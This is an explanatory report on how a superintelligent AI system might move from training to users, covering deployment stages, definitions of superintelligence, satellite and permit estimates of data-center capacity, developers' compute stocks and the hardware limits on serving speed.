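# How a superintelligent AI system would be deployed, from training cluster to users

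## The stages between training and use

A superintelligent AI system is one that far surpasses the best humans in virtually every cognitive field. Deploying an AI system means making it available for real work, whether to the developer's own staff or to the public. By most accounts, nobody has yet built a superintelligent system, but companies have deployed many frontier models, which are models at or near the highest capability any developer has reached at the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was one when Anthropic released it in February 2026, though newer models have since overtaken it. Deployment of a superintelligent system would most likely begin the same way, and a model can be delayed at several stages. The developer may lack the chips to run the model for everyone who wants it, testers may find something alarming, or a law or the company's own policy may forbid a release. Which of these would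 delay release the longest is an open question, and the answer affects whether the public would get access within weeks of the system's completion or only years later.

### From training run to customer

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues divide the development of an AI system into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring the system after release, and note that the stages overlap in practice. Pretraining is the most demanding of the early stages. Developers feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. For text, the network is trained to predict the next token, a piece of text that is often only part of a word ("unbelievable" might split into "un", "believ" and "able"). When a prediction is poor, the training algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the network's nodes.

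Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Because these chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, where a chip that does the same work twice as fast as an Nvidia H100 counts as two.

Pretraining yields a base model, which has broad knowledge but little polish. In spring 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was promoting one called Spud, which he described as "a new pre-train", according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* Developers then refine the base model, in large part by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this well because a computer can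 check the answer. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, says he became confident in the approach in mid-2023, when a research project called RLSlow gave the first results suggesting that OpenAI could scale it up and so get pretrained models to form their own chains of thought. A chain of thought is the working that a model writes out before it answers. Developers alternate between this kind of training and testing until the model meets their specification.

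Training produces a file of weights, the numbers the model has learned. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A finished model is therefore easy to copy, though running it for many people is much harder.

Serving, or inference, is the work of running a trained model to answer users' requests. When a lawyer pastes in a long contract and asks for a summary, the accelerators first process the contract and the question all at once, a stage called prefill. They then generate the summary one token at a time, which is called decode. The KV cache stores intermediate results for the text so far in accelerator memory while the conversation runs.

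The developer can also use more computing on a single task while the model is in use, called test-time compute, by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts in parallel. Bengio and colleagues illustrate longer reasoning with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without explicit reasoning answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model considered a pencil, a candle and coffee beans before correctly settling on the coffee bean. The same weights can therefore perform at quite different levels depending on how much computing is used for each question. A system might be superintelligent only when its developer spends heavily on every answer, in which case the version that ordinary customers could afford might not be superintelligent.

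Before anyone uses a model for real work, developers usually build a system around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters. Developers also turn models into agents by writing software that lets a model use tools and carry out a plan over many steps.

The first users are normally the developer's own employees. Internal deployment means the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without any outside release. A famous example came in November 2026, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved for more than 150 years. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, reported that he had worked with a research version of Claude that no customer could use. Outsiders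 seldom see internal deployment this clearly, and Bengio and colleagues count it among the areas the public knows least about.

Testing runs alongside internal use and often continues after it. Evaluators look mainly for dangerous abilities, and several developers have defined capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards. OpenAI had a "High" threshold for hacking ability when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. According to Transformer's *Going in blind*, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached this threshold but could not rule it out, so it took precautions as if the model had.

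Safeguards are measures against misuse or against unauthorized actions by the model itself. A developer may train the model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, add a classifier that blocks such requests before they reach it, and monitor accounts for people who keep trying. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers layer such measures so that the failure of one does less harm. In tests, sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards around half of the time when they had ten attempts.

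In a restricted release, a developer gives only selected outside users access to a model. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. It said the model's hacking ability made it too dangerous for the public, and gave access to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Big Technology asked whether the real reason might be a shortage of the computing needed to serve the model widely. It is hard for outsiders to tell, because either reason would lead a company to start with a short list of customers.

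General release opens a model to any customer who accepts the terms, through an app or through a programming interface that lets other companies build the model into their own products. It can happen in stages. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional work and integration into other products on November 17, 2026, and began offering a version of Sol for everyday conversation in ChatGPT on November 23, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

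In all these cases the weights stay on machines that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can withdraw the model or change the safeguards. Some developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team in China, publish the weights for anyone to download. People can then run their own copies without the developer's controls, and no one can recall the files. The strongest models have mostly stayed closed, but the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind closed ones in late 2025. If that lag persisted, it would roughly limit how long any developer could keep a given level of capability to itself, at least from people with the hardware to run the models.

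After release, developers watch how people use a model, fix faults and fine-tune it further without repeating the pretraining. The next version often starts from the updated model.

### What "superintelligent" means, and how close current systems are

The definition at the start of this section is based on one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a 1990s paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he described an intellect that would easily outdo the most gifted people at almost everything, from original scientific work to sound judgment and dealing with others. Some researchers set the bar higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report from Google DeepMind, compares a superintelligent system with large organizations of humans. By that standard, the system would have to outdo something like a whole pharmaceutical company, not just match the best chemist and the best lawyer.

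By either standard, the strongest models seem to have fallen short as of late November 2026. Mills, whose article drew on more than two dozen sources, wrote that top AI leaders had long forecast a technology that would far surpass human intellect in virtually every field, and that the internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic had "yet to cross that threshold". The same sources described those models as far more powerful than anything the two companies had released. In a statement on limits to AI development, OpenAI also referred to superintelligence as still to come. There is no agreed test for superintelligence, so these are judgments, and the people best placed to judge are employed by the companies concerned.

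On November 22, two days after Alpöge announced his proof, Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a long-standing skeptic, replied that cars still could not drive themselves in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds pick up in about 20 hours of practice, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). LeCun's examples come from the physical world, so some of them don't count against Musk if the definition is limited to cognitive fields. A bigger problem for Musk is that the definition covers every such field. The proof looks solid. Exame reported that the communities around Lean, a proof-checking program, and its library Mathlib said they had verified it. But it is a result in one field, and training works unusually well in mathematics because computers can check the answers.

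Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, takes a position between the two. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026), written for Business Standard, summarizes a post in which he argued that a lack of intelligence no longer keeps current models from surpassing humanity in every field. He thinks they still lack "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Wang has a commercial interest in the claim, but if he is right, part of the last stretch toward superintelligence would come after release, or at least after internal use begins, because a model gets much of its plumbing (its connections to tools, data and laboratories) when people put it to work.

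The term also has a second, official meaning in the United States. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" instead. *What's In A Name?* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that the legal definition has not changed. A federal document on "Super Intelligence" may therefore concern ordinary software, and its title is not evidence that anyone has built a system of the kind Bostrom described.

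### One launch or many versions

People tend to picture the arrival of such a system in one of two ways, and in one of them somebody switches on a single system at a single moment. This picture usually comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which emphasized an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine becomes able to improve itself and soon far exceeds human ability. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* introduced the book as a study of the aftermath of an event, the arrival of strong machine intelligence. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) summarized the book's argument as a warning of a danger greater than nuclear weapons. If one machine far surpasses everyone in days or weeks, restricted releases and price lists are hardly relevant.

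Bostrom himself now treats the single launch as a simplification. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when a launch would be worth its risk to people now alive. His simplest model supposes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because medicine would hold death rates at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it lengthens the average remaining life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97 percent. This calculation treats the launch and its effects as happening at one date. In a footnote, he concedes that there may instead be "a more continuous and distributed process" of advances and deployments, but he expects his conclusions to carry over.

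A model that treats creating a superintelligent system and fully deploying it as a single event can't show how fast the system would reach people, because it leaves out the time between having the system and everyone being able to use it. The simplification may still be adequate for deciding whether to launch. Bostrom's own advice depends on that interval, because for many settings of his fuller models, the best course is to move quickly to the capability and then pause briefly before full deployment.

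In the other picture, companies ship a series of versions, each somewhat better than the last, to existing customers. Every frontier model so far has arrived this way. The releases can be irregular. In autumn 2026, for example, OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria, then released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol to professional users and brought a version of Sol to ChatGPT six days later. Customers who saw the new models may not have noticed that GPT-6.1 Astra was missing.

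Much thinking about policy rests on this second picture. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* contrasts two schools of thought. One regards AI as "normal technology", which spreads as the printing press and the internet did and leaves society time to adapt, and the other is concerned with superintelligence. The Google DeepMind report is about superintelligence, but according to its summary, the image of one transformative change could also be inaccurate if progress keeps accelerating after AI reaches human level. One of the four pathways it considers involves large collectives of AI agents working together. Superintelligence might then emerge on the serving machines, from very many copies of a model that was not superintelligent by itself, so a form of deployment would come before superintelligence.

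The record supports a series of versions as the starting assumption, but it covers only systems that were not superintelligent and that companies chose to release. A developer's internal models can be well ahead of its public ones, and the gap would widen if companies adopted a proposal, now being debated by their staff, to keep the strongest models in-house. If a company released a model after keeping it internal for a long time, the public would see something much like a single launch, even if the developer had seen twenty versions.

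### Where evidence about the route comes from

No superintelligent system exists yet, so nobody can observe how one is deployed, and developers keep much of the process private even for existing systems. No single kind of evidence covers every stage. Data centers are too large to hide, so satellite images and building permits can show where training and serving hardware is located. Researchers can calculate how fast that hardware could answer requests from the chips' specifications, but they have to measure its actual speed. They can only estimate how many copies could run at once, and those estimates are only as good as the assumptions behind them. The most candid sources on how companies use models internally are often incident reports, written because something went wrong. Controlled tests show what a model does under conditions that evaluators choose, and the results inform decisions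 about release. Case histories of earlier models record how long each step took and why, while company policies and laws set out who is supposed to get access and when. Company accounts and customer surveys provide evidence about who actually uses a model after release, which depends on price, shortages and habit.

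## Training clusters in satellite images, permits and filings

A cluster that trains a frontier model fills several very large buildings and can draw as much electricity as a city, so outsiders can measure it without the developer's help. Its size matters for deployment because the obvious place to run a newly trained superintelligent system would be the chips that had just trained it. If those chips couldn't serve everyone who wanted the system, the developer would have to take chips from other work, rent more or wait for new buildings.

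### Measuring a data center from outside

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps the fullest public record of AI data centers, and its *Methodology* explains how its researchers compile it. They start from news reports, company announcements and satellite images, and sometimes find one site while looking for another. Their search for Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, turned up Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about. From above, an AI data center looks much like a warehouse, except that it has rows of cooling units outside or on the roof, a line of diesel backup generators and an electrical substation nearby.

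The cooling units are the most useful clue, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. The researchers fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to predict a unit's capacity from features such as the number and width of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model's estimate was 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 MW using industry conversions. The researchers estimate IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment can draw, by dividing the cooling capacity by a factor that allows for heat from lighting and power supplies.

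The estimate for Omaha is one of the method's better results. According to the product specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity could be double or half what the model predicts. When the researchers compared the model with other evidence about particular sites, its estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference values, but they had tuned it on the same data, so the error at a new site could well be larger. They estimate that an IT power figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, so a site listed at 1,000 MW might easily be 750 or 1,300. Misidentifying the type of cooler causes larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings, each of which can hold tens of thousands of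 chips, have no obvious fans.

Permits can help researchers estimate a site's power. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a company usually needs an air-quality permit before it installs them, and the application lists their number and power. Companies often buy enough backup generators to carry a site's whole peak load, in which case the generators' combined power matches that load. But the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup than that. A permit also describes a plan, which the company may later shrink, expand or delay, and many local governments don't put permits online.

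Chip counts give a better estimate when a company discloses them. Crusoe, which developed OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, disclosed that each building there holds 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, as Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes. Each GPU needs about 1,833 watts once its share of the server is included, and networking and other equipment add roughly 14 percent:

50,000 × 1,833 W × 1.14 ≈ 104 MW

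Crusoe's own figure was 103 MW per building. Each of these GPUs does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so a building holds about 127,000 H100-equivalents. When nobody discloses which chips a site uses, Epoch AI infers them from its records of which chips each company owned, assuming that chips start running about three months after they are sold.

Confusion over product names can double an accelerator count. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two GPUs, but companies often use the name for just one of them. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* counted 400,000 GB200 boards, and therefore 800,000 accelerators, for the finished Abilene site. Eight buildings with 50,000 accelerators each would hold only 400,000. The lower count fits the power figures better, because the higher one would put 100,000 accelerators in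 a 103 MW building. Each would have only about 1,030 watts, a little over half of what an accelerator needs in its server.

Other groups do similar work, though not always in public. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based estimates to companies. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists points out that Epoch's published method doesn't explain in detail how to read the images. Anyone checking a site from the images alone would have to work much of that out for themselves.

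### The largest sites in late 2026

In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on November 6, the largest operating site is the one that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is second by power and first by computing capacity. Its owner is SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, formerly called xAI. Later in November, Epoch AI gave these figures for the four largest sites by power:

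| Site | Chip owner | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

The two rankings differ because the sites use different chips. New Carlisle runs on Amazon's Trainium2, which does less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's recent GPUs, so the site gets about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while Abilene gets nearly 1,240.

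Some of these numbers are more certain than others. On September 10, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, totaling 618 MW. The other 206 MW in the table is an inference. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Building 8 looked in March 2026 roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, so Epoch AI assumed that it would open about seven months later, in early November. Epoch AI also revises its figures often. Its *AI data centers updates* for November, for example, cut the projected number of one type of Huawei chip at a single site from 100,700 to 23,300.

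Even the rankings can shift in this way. Epoch AI's chart of the largest site at each date shows Meta's Prometheus holding the record in late May 2026, at about 760,000 H100-equivalents. By late November it was no longer in the top five by computing capacity, although fifth place required only 637,000, so the researchers had presumably cut their estimate. In the same chart, the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It rose roughly tenfold in two years, so one bad estimate wouldn't overturn the trend.

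The 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks have a combined 15.1 GW of IT power. Their total demand, including cooling, could reach 19.6 GW, well above New York City's peak of about 11 GW. Epoch AI estimates that these sites hold only 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. Much of the rest is probably in data centers under 100 MW, which get less news coverage and are harder to spot. A secret cluster the size of Colossus 2 is unlikely in the United States, but records of data centers elsewhere are much less complete.

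### How one training run uses a site

OpenAI's largest known run produced GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI said the run used more than 100,000 GPUs at the Texas Stargate site. The company's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, covers test scores, prices and safeguards but not hardware. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reported that Brockman, OpenAI's president, told the newsletter Stratechery that this was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave a similar number, which PC Gamer took to mean server racks. That can't be right, because at 72 GPUs per rack, 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs.

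The building records fit OpenAI's account. Two Abilene buildings, with room for 100,000 GPUs, were running by the end of December 2025, and two more opened around late May 2026, a little over three months before Astra's release. OpenAI could have started training in the first two buildings and expanded into the others, or trained the model quickly once all four were open. Either way, the site had enough chips, but that doesn't prove OpenAI used them as it said. The other two accounts come from OpenAI's president and its chip supplier. If the number is right, the run used about a quarter of the chips now at Abilene.

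No single chip can hold a model of this kind during training. Training software commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory for each weight, because it stores the weight, the latest correction to it and running averages of past corrections. A model with a trillion weights would therefore need about 16 terabytes, the full memory of 80 chips with 200 gigabytes each, before counting the text that the model is processing. So engineers split the model across chips, giving some the early layers and others the later ones, and often divide the calculations within a layer as well. If one copy occupied 1,000 chips, a cluster of 100,000 could hold 100 copies.

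Engineers then split the data too, and each copy works on a different batch of text. At the end of a step, every copy has its own corrections to the weights. The chips average these over the network and apply the result everywhere, so all 100 copies are identical again before the next step. One late data transfer can therefore leave GPUs idle across the job, and a single step can involve many millions of transfers, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026).

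A broken network link often used to crash the training run, and engineers had to restart it from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the other numbers needed to resume. If each accelerator, together with its cables and its share of the server, failed once in five years, a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure about every 26 minutes. With a checkpoint every ten minutes and five minutes to restart, each failure would waste about ten minutes on average, so failures would take up more than a third of the cluster's time.

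OpenAI and five partners, including Nvidia and Microsoft, developed a network protocol to prevent many of these crashes. It splits each 800-gigabit connection into eight 100-gigabit connections through separate networks, and spreads the pieces of each transfer across hundreds of paths. When a piece goes missing, the sender stops using that path within microseconds, whereas a conventional network could take seconds or tens of seconds to recover from a failure. If a GPU's network interface loses one of its eight connections, the run continues with up to an eighth less capacity at that interface. Most failed links recover within a minute.

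The split also makes the network simpler. A switch with 64 ports at full speed can instead have 512 ports at an eighth of the speed. In a network with two layers of switches, each lower switch uses half of its ports for GPUs and half for the layer above, so the largest network has 512 × 256 = 131,072 GPUs. With 64-port switches, the same layout could connect only 2,048. A two-layer network could connect all the GPUs in the Astra run if OpenAI's count is right and not too far above 100,000.

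OpenAI reports that links sometimes failed several times a minute during training with no measurable effect, and that its staff rebooted four switches during one recent run without telling the team in charge of it. OpenAI is describing its own invention here, and its account covers network faults but not how many accelerators failed or how often a run still had to restart. But the protocol already runs on all of OpenAI's largest GB200 clusters, and Astra shows that a run of this size can finish. Keeping 100,000 chips working together no longer looks like the step most likely to delay a new system.

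### Reinforcement learning and training across several sites

Much of this applies to pretraining, which uses existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to generate the text it trains on. For a programming task, a model might make 16 attempts of 20,000 tokens each, which a program would then test. The chips have to generate each attempt token by token, as they do when the model serves users. The later update to the weights can process all the tokens of an attempt at once, because they have already been generated. As tasks get longer, generating the attempts tends to take a larger share of the computation.

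Training and serving therefore need increasingly similar machines. Chips that have spent weeks producing attempts for reinforcement learning already have the model loaded and the software for generating text, so they could start answering requests from employees or customers with little change to the hardware. In summer 2025, weeks after the first racks arrived at Abilene, OpenAI said it was running "early training and inference workloads" there, according to the trade publication R&D World.

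Reinforcement learning is also easier to spread over several sites. Light takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through optical fiber, much longer than the microseconds a cluster's network takes to respond. Chips that share the calculations within a layer exchange results many times in each step, so they need to be close together. Complete copies of the model exchange corrections only once per step, so they can be farther apart if the connection is fast enough. For the trillion-weight model, at two bytes per correction, a site would have to send two terabytes each step. Sending that in one second would take 16 terabits per second, or 20 of the 800-gigabit connections at full capacity. A remote site that only writes attempts needs far less bandwidth, because it receives new weights only occasionally and sends back text, which takes about 100 kilobytes per 20,000 tokens.

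Larger training runs may push developers to spread a single run across several sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that, if trends held, the largest run in two years could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the capacity of any site operating in late 2026. OpenAI uses the same network protocol in Abilene and in Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers, which should make it easier to move work between them, but its engineers don't describe any run that used both.

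### How much computing each developer has

A developer could serve a new system from all its sites, so its total stock of chips matters more for deployment than its biggest cluster. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 0.2 GW of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides the power added each year among the chips Nvidia was selling at about that time. It estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

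The estimate depends heavily on what OpenAI meant by 1.9 GW. If the figure included cooling, the total would be only a little over a million H100-equivalents, but the researchers think that unlikely. As a second line of evidence, they cite the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, which would pay for about 1.64 million H100-equivalents at plausible rental prices. The agreement is reassuring because the power and spending figures come from different kinds of records.

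Anthropic's total is harder to estimate. An OpenAI memo to investors put it at 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but OpenAI is a competitor with reasons to distort the number. Anthropic also reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on computing that year, though late growth and cheaper chips may explain the gap. Satellite evidence indicates that the New Carlisle site alone had around 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Anthropic also rents many chips elsewhere, so a total above one million seems reasonable.

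OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. This estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which its author calls more tentative than the institute's usual data work. It puts the worldwide total at about 16 million operating H100-equivalents, of which OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent. Google owned roughly a quarter of the world's AI chips, but it rents many of them to customers and uses others for jobs such as recommending content. Other chips run smaller developers' models, image and video generators, and research in fields such as biology.

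A developer with a superintelligent system might get more chips by outbidding other users, without waiting for construction. Something similar happened in 2026, when Anthropic rented xAI's entire Colossus 1 data center, which had about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for it and part of Colossus 2, more than it had spent on all its computing in 2025. Outbidding other users was already getting expensive, as the hourly price of a GPU rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026.

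The reserve of computing capacity outside OpenAI and Anthropic may not last. OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. If the two companies together started with 20 percent of the world total and their share grew by a third each year, they would have about 40 percent after two and a half years and over 80 percent after five. At that point they could grow only as fast as the industry could make chips and build data centers.

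### How long new capacity takes

Construction takes between just over a year and about 3.6 years at the sites Epoch follows, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). At Abilene, one of the faster sites, workers began clearing land for the first two buildings at the end of May 2024, and Building 1 was fully operational 16 months later, in late September 2025. The eight-building site took about 29 months, if the last two opened when expected.

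Abilene had power early partly because the site already had a substation, built in 2022 and enlarged to 200 MW in 2024, which Epoch AI considers enough for the first two buildings. A second substation, for 1 GW, was unfinished when Building 1 opened and didn't look complete until July 2026. Crusoe also put gas turbines on the site. A developer that starts on empty land with no grid connection could finish its buildings before it has power for them.

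Installing the chips takes much less time. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it. By the end of that year it had cut this to weeks. At Abilene, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from above in late March 2026 but probably didn't start full operation until late May. A building that looks finished from above may therefore still be a couple of months from full operation.

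The longest waits for computing capacity appear in contracts. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports, from the prospectus for the company's stock offering, that Anthropic has committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on future computing and infrastructure. For $125 billion to $150 billion of that, the capacity starts only between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic also warns investors in the prospectus that its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, compete with it and could put their own needs first. It has begun leasing data centers more directly, partly to reduce that risk. Companies have a legal duty to describe such risks to investors, so they tend to be more candid in a prospectus than in a launch announcement. However, the prospectus gives the commitments in dollars, and the number of chips that money will buy depends on prices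 years from now.

Plans also change after the signing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI intended to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took an adjacent 900 MW site. Construction on the second phase of Fairwater in Wisconsin paused in January 2025, but Epoch AI now expects the site to reach 2,263 MW in 2028, which would make it the largest on Epoch AI's list. OpenAI is also building a large site in Shackelford County, Texas, which is projected to be finished at the end of 2028.

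If a superintelligent system arrived before those sites opened, its developer would have to use chips that were already running. The developer could rearrange them within weeks or months, but a data center started to meet demand for the system would probably take more than a year to add capacity. Money may also be a limit. Epoch AI expected worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026. Once the leading developers had absorbed most of the existing supply, fourfold annual growth would require that spending to more than double every year.

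### What the machines are doing

Satellite images, permits and filings don't show what a developer is running inside the buildings. Sometimes it is unclear even who uses a site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks this as speculative. Three companies use Colossus 2, and outsiders seldom know how companies that share a site divide it.

Power estimates give a site's capacity. Its actual draw typically averages 60 to 80 percent of that, and the gap could be due to maintenance or idle chips. H100-equivalents measure a chip's top speed at the 8-bit arithmetic common in training, but not how fast it can move data from memory, which matters a great deal when a model generates answers one token at a time.

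The same cooling units run whether the chips are pretraining a model, generating attempts for reinforcement learning or answering customers. A developer could finish a superintelligent system at Abilene and restrict it to its own researchers for six months without changing how the site looks in satellite images.

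## Serving speed calculated from hardware limits

A developer can calculate how fast a new system could answer on the available chips, and how many conversations it could run at once, using only the chips' specifications and a few facts about the model. The results are upper limits. Pope, Douglas and colleagues (*Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, 2022) developed the method at Google to decide how to spread PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, over dozens of TPUs. It works for any transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models.

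The method uses three numbers to describe a machine: its memory capacity, how many operations it can do per second, and its memory bandwidth, which is how fast its chips can move data from memory to their arithmetic circuits.

### Why models read faster than they write

In one of Google's configurations, 64 TPUs read a 2,048-token prompt in 0.29 seconds and then took 1.82 seconds to write 64 tokens. Each token took about 200 times as long to write as to read, although the arithmetic is nearly the same. Every weight that the model uses for a token takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so

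operations per token ≈ 2 × active weights

Active weights are the ones the model uses for a given token, which in some designs are only a small part of the total.

The difference comes from memory. The arithmetic circuits can store very little, so the chips have to fetch the weights from memory again for every pass through the model. Prefill processes all 2,048 tokens of the prompt in one pass, so each weight is used in 4,096 operations per fetch. Decode produces one token per conversation in each pass, so each weight is used in only two operations per conversation.

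Modern hardware can do far more than two operations in the time it takes to fetch a weight. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs of the kind installed at OpenAI's Abilene site. Nvidia's datasheet (2026) lists 720 petaflops for 8-bit arithmetic, or 720 quadrillion operations per second, and a memory bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second. A footnote says the 720 petaflops figure assumes "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some zeros. Ordinary calculations run at half that speed, or 360 petaflops, so the rack can do 625 of these operations in the time it takes to read one byte.

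With one-byte weights, a decode pass for a single conversation needs only two operations per byte read, so memory bandwidth limits the speed and nearly all the arithmetic capacity is unused. In prefill, the arithmetic for a prompt of thousands of tokens takes longer than fetching the weights, so the chips run much closer to their rated speed. With large batches, Pope and colleagues reached 76 percent of the TPUs' peak in prefill but only 33 percent in decode.

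### Batching and the KV cache

Developers make better use of each pass by batching, which means processing one token from each of many conversations together, so that the chips fetch the weights once for all of them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, calculates the batch size at which the arithmetic takes as long as fetching the weights. For a model that uses all its weights for every token, at one byte per weight, this is about 312 conversations on the GB200 rack. Adding a conversation to a smaller batch barely lengthens the pass, at least while conversations are short, but beyond that size each added conversation slows down all the others.

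Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides most of the network into groups of weights called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) applies Google's method to one such model, Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion for each token. Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

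This design saves a lot of arithmetic but very little fetching, because different conversations use different experts. If a model uses a random 5 percent of its weights for each token, a batch of b conversations uses a fraction 1 − 0.95^b of the weights, which is 64 percent for 20 conversations and more than 99 percent for 100. Each weight serves only one conversation in 20, so the batch would have to be 20 times as large, about 6,250 conversations, before arithmetic became the limit.

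Batches of that size need many chips. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) gives a cost of $9.41 per million tokens for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on what appears to be a single eight-GPU server. Even that figure requires a hundred users to each accept six tokens a second. On a cluster of 96 GPUs, the cost falls to $0.26. A small company with a copy of the weights could therefore run such a model, but each answer would cost it much more than it would cost a large company.

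Conversations in a batch can share the weights, but each has its own KV cache. When a transformer writes a token, it compares that token with the earlier ones in the conversation, a step called attention. In the usual design, the chips have to read the conversation's whole cache for every new token. This gives two limits:

time per decode step ≥ (weight bytes read + KV-cache bytes read) ÷ memory bandwidth

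number of conversations ≤ (memory − weight bytes) ÷ KV cache per conversation

Cache size per token varies widely between designs. Pope and colleagues calculated that a model of PaLM's size with conventional attention would need 3 terabytes for 512 conversations of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.9 megabytes per token. Erdil puts Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights, at 360 kilobytes per token and DeepSeek-V3 at 60 kilobytes. Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6 imply 35 kilobytes. Attention consists of many parallel parts called heads, and newer designs save memory by letting several heads share the same stored numbers or by compressing those numbers.

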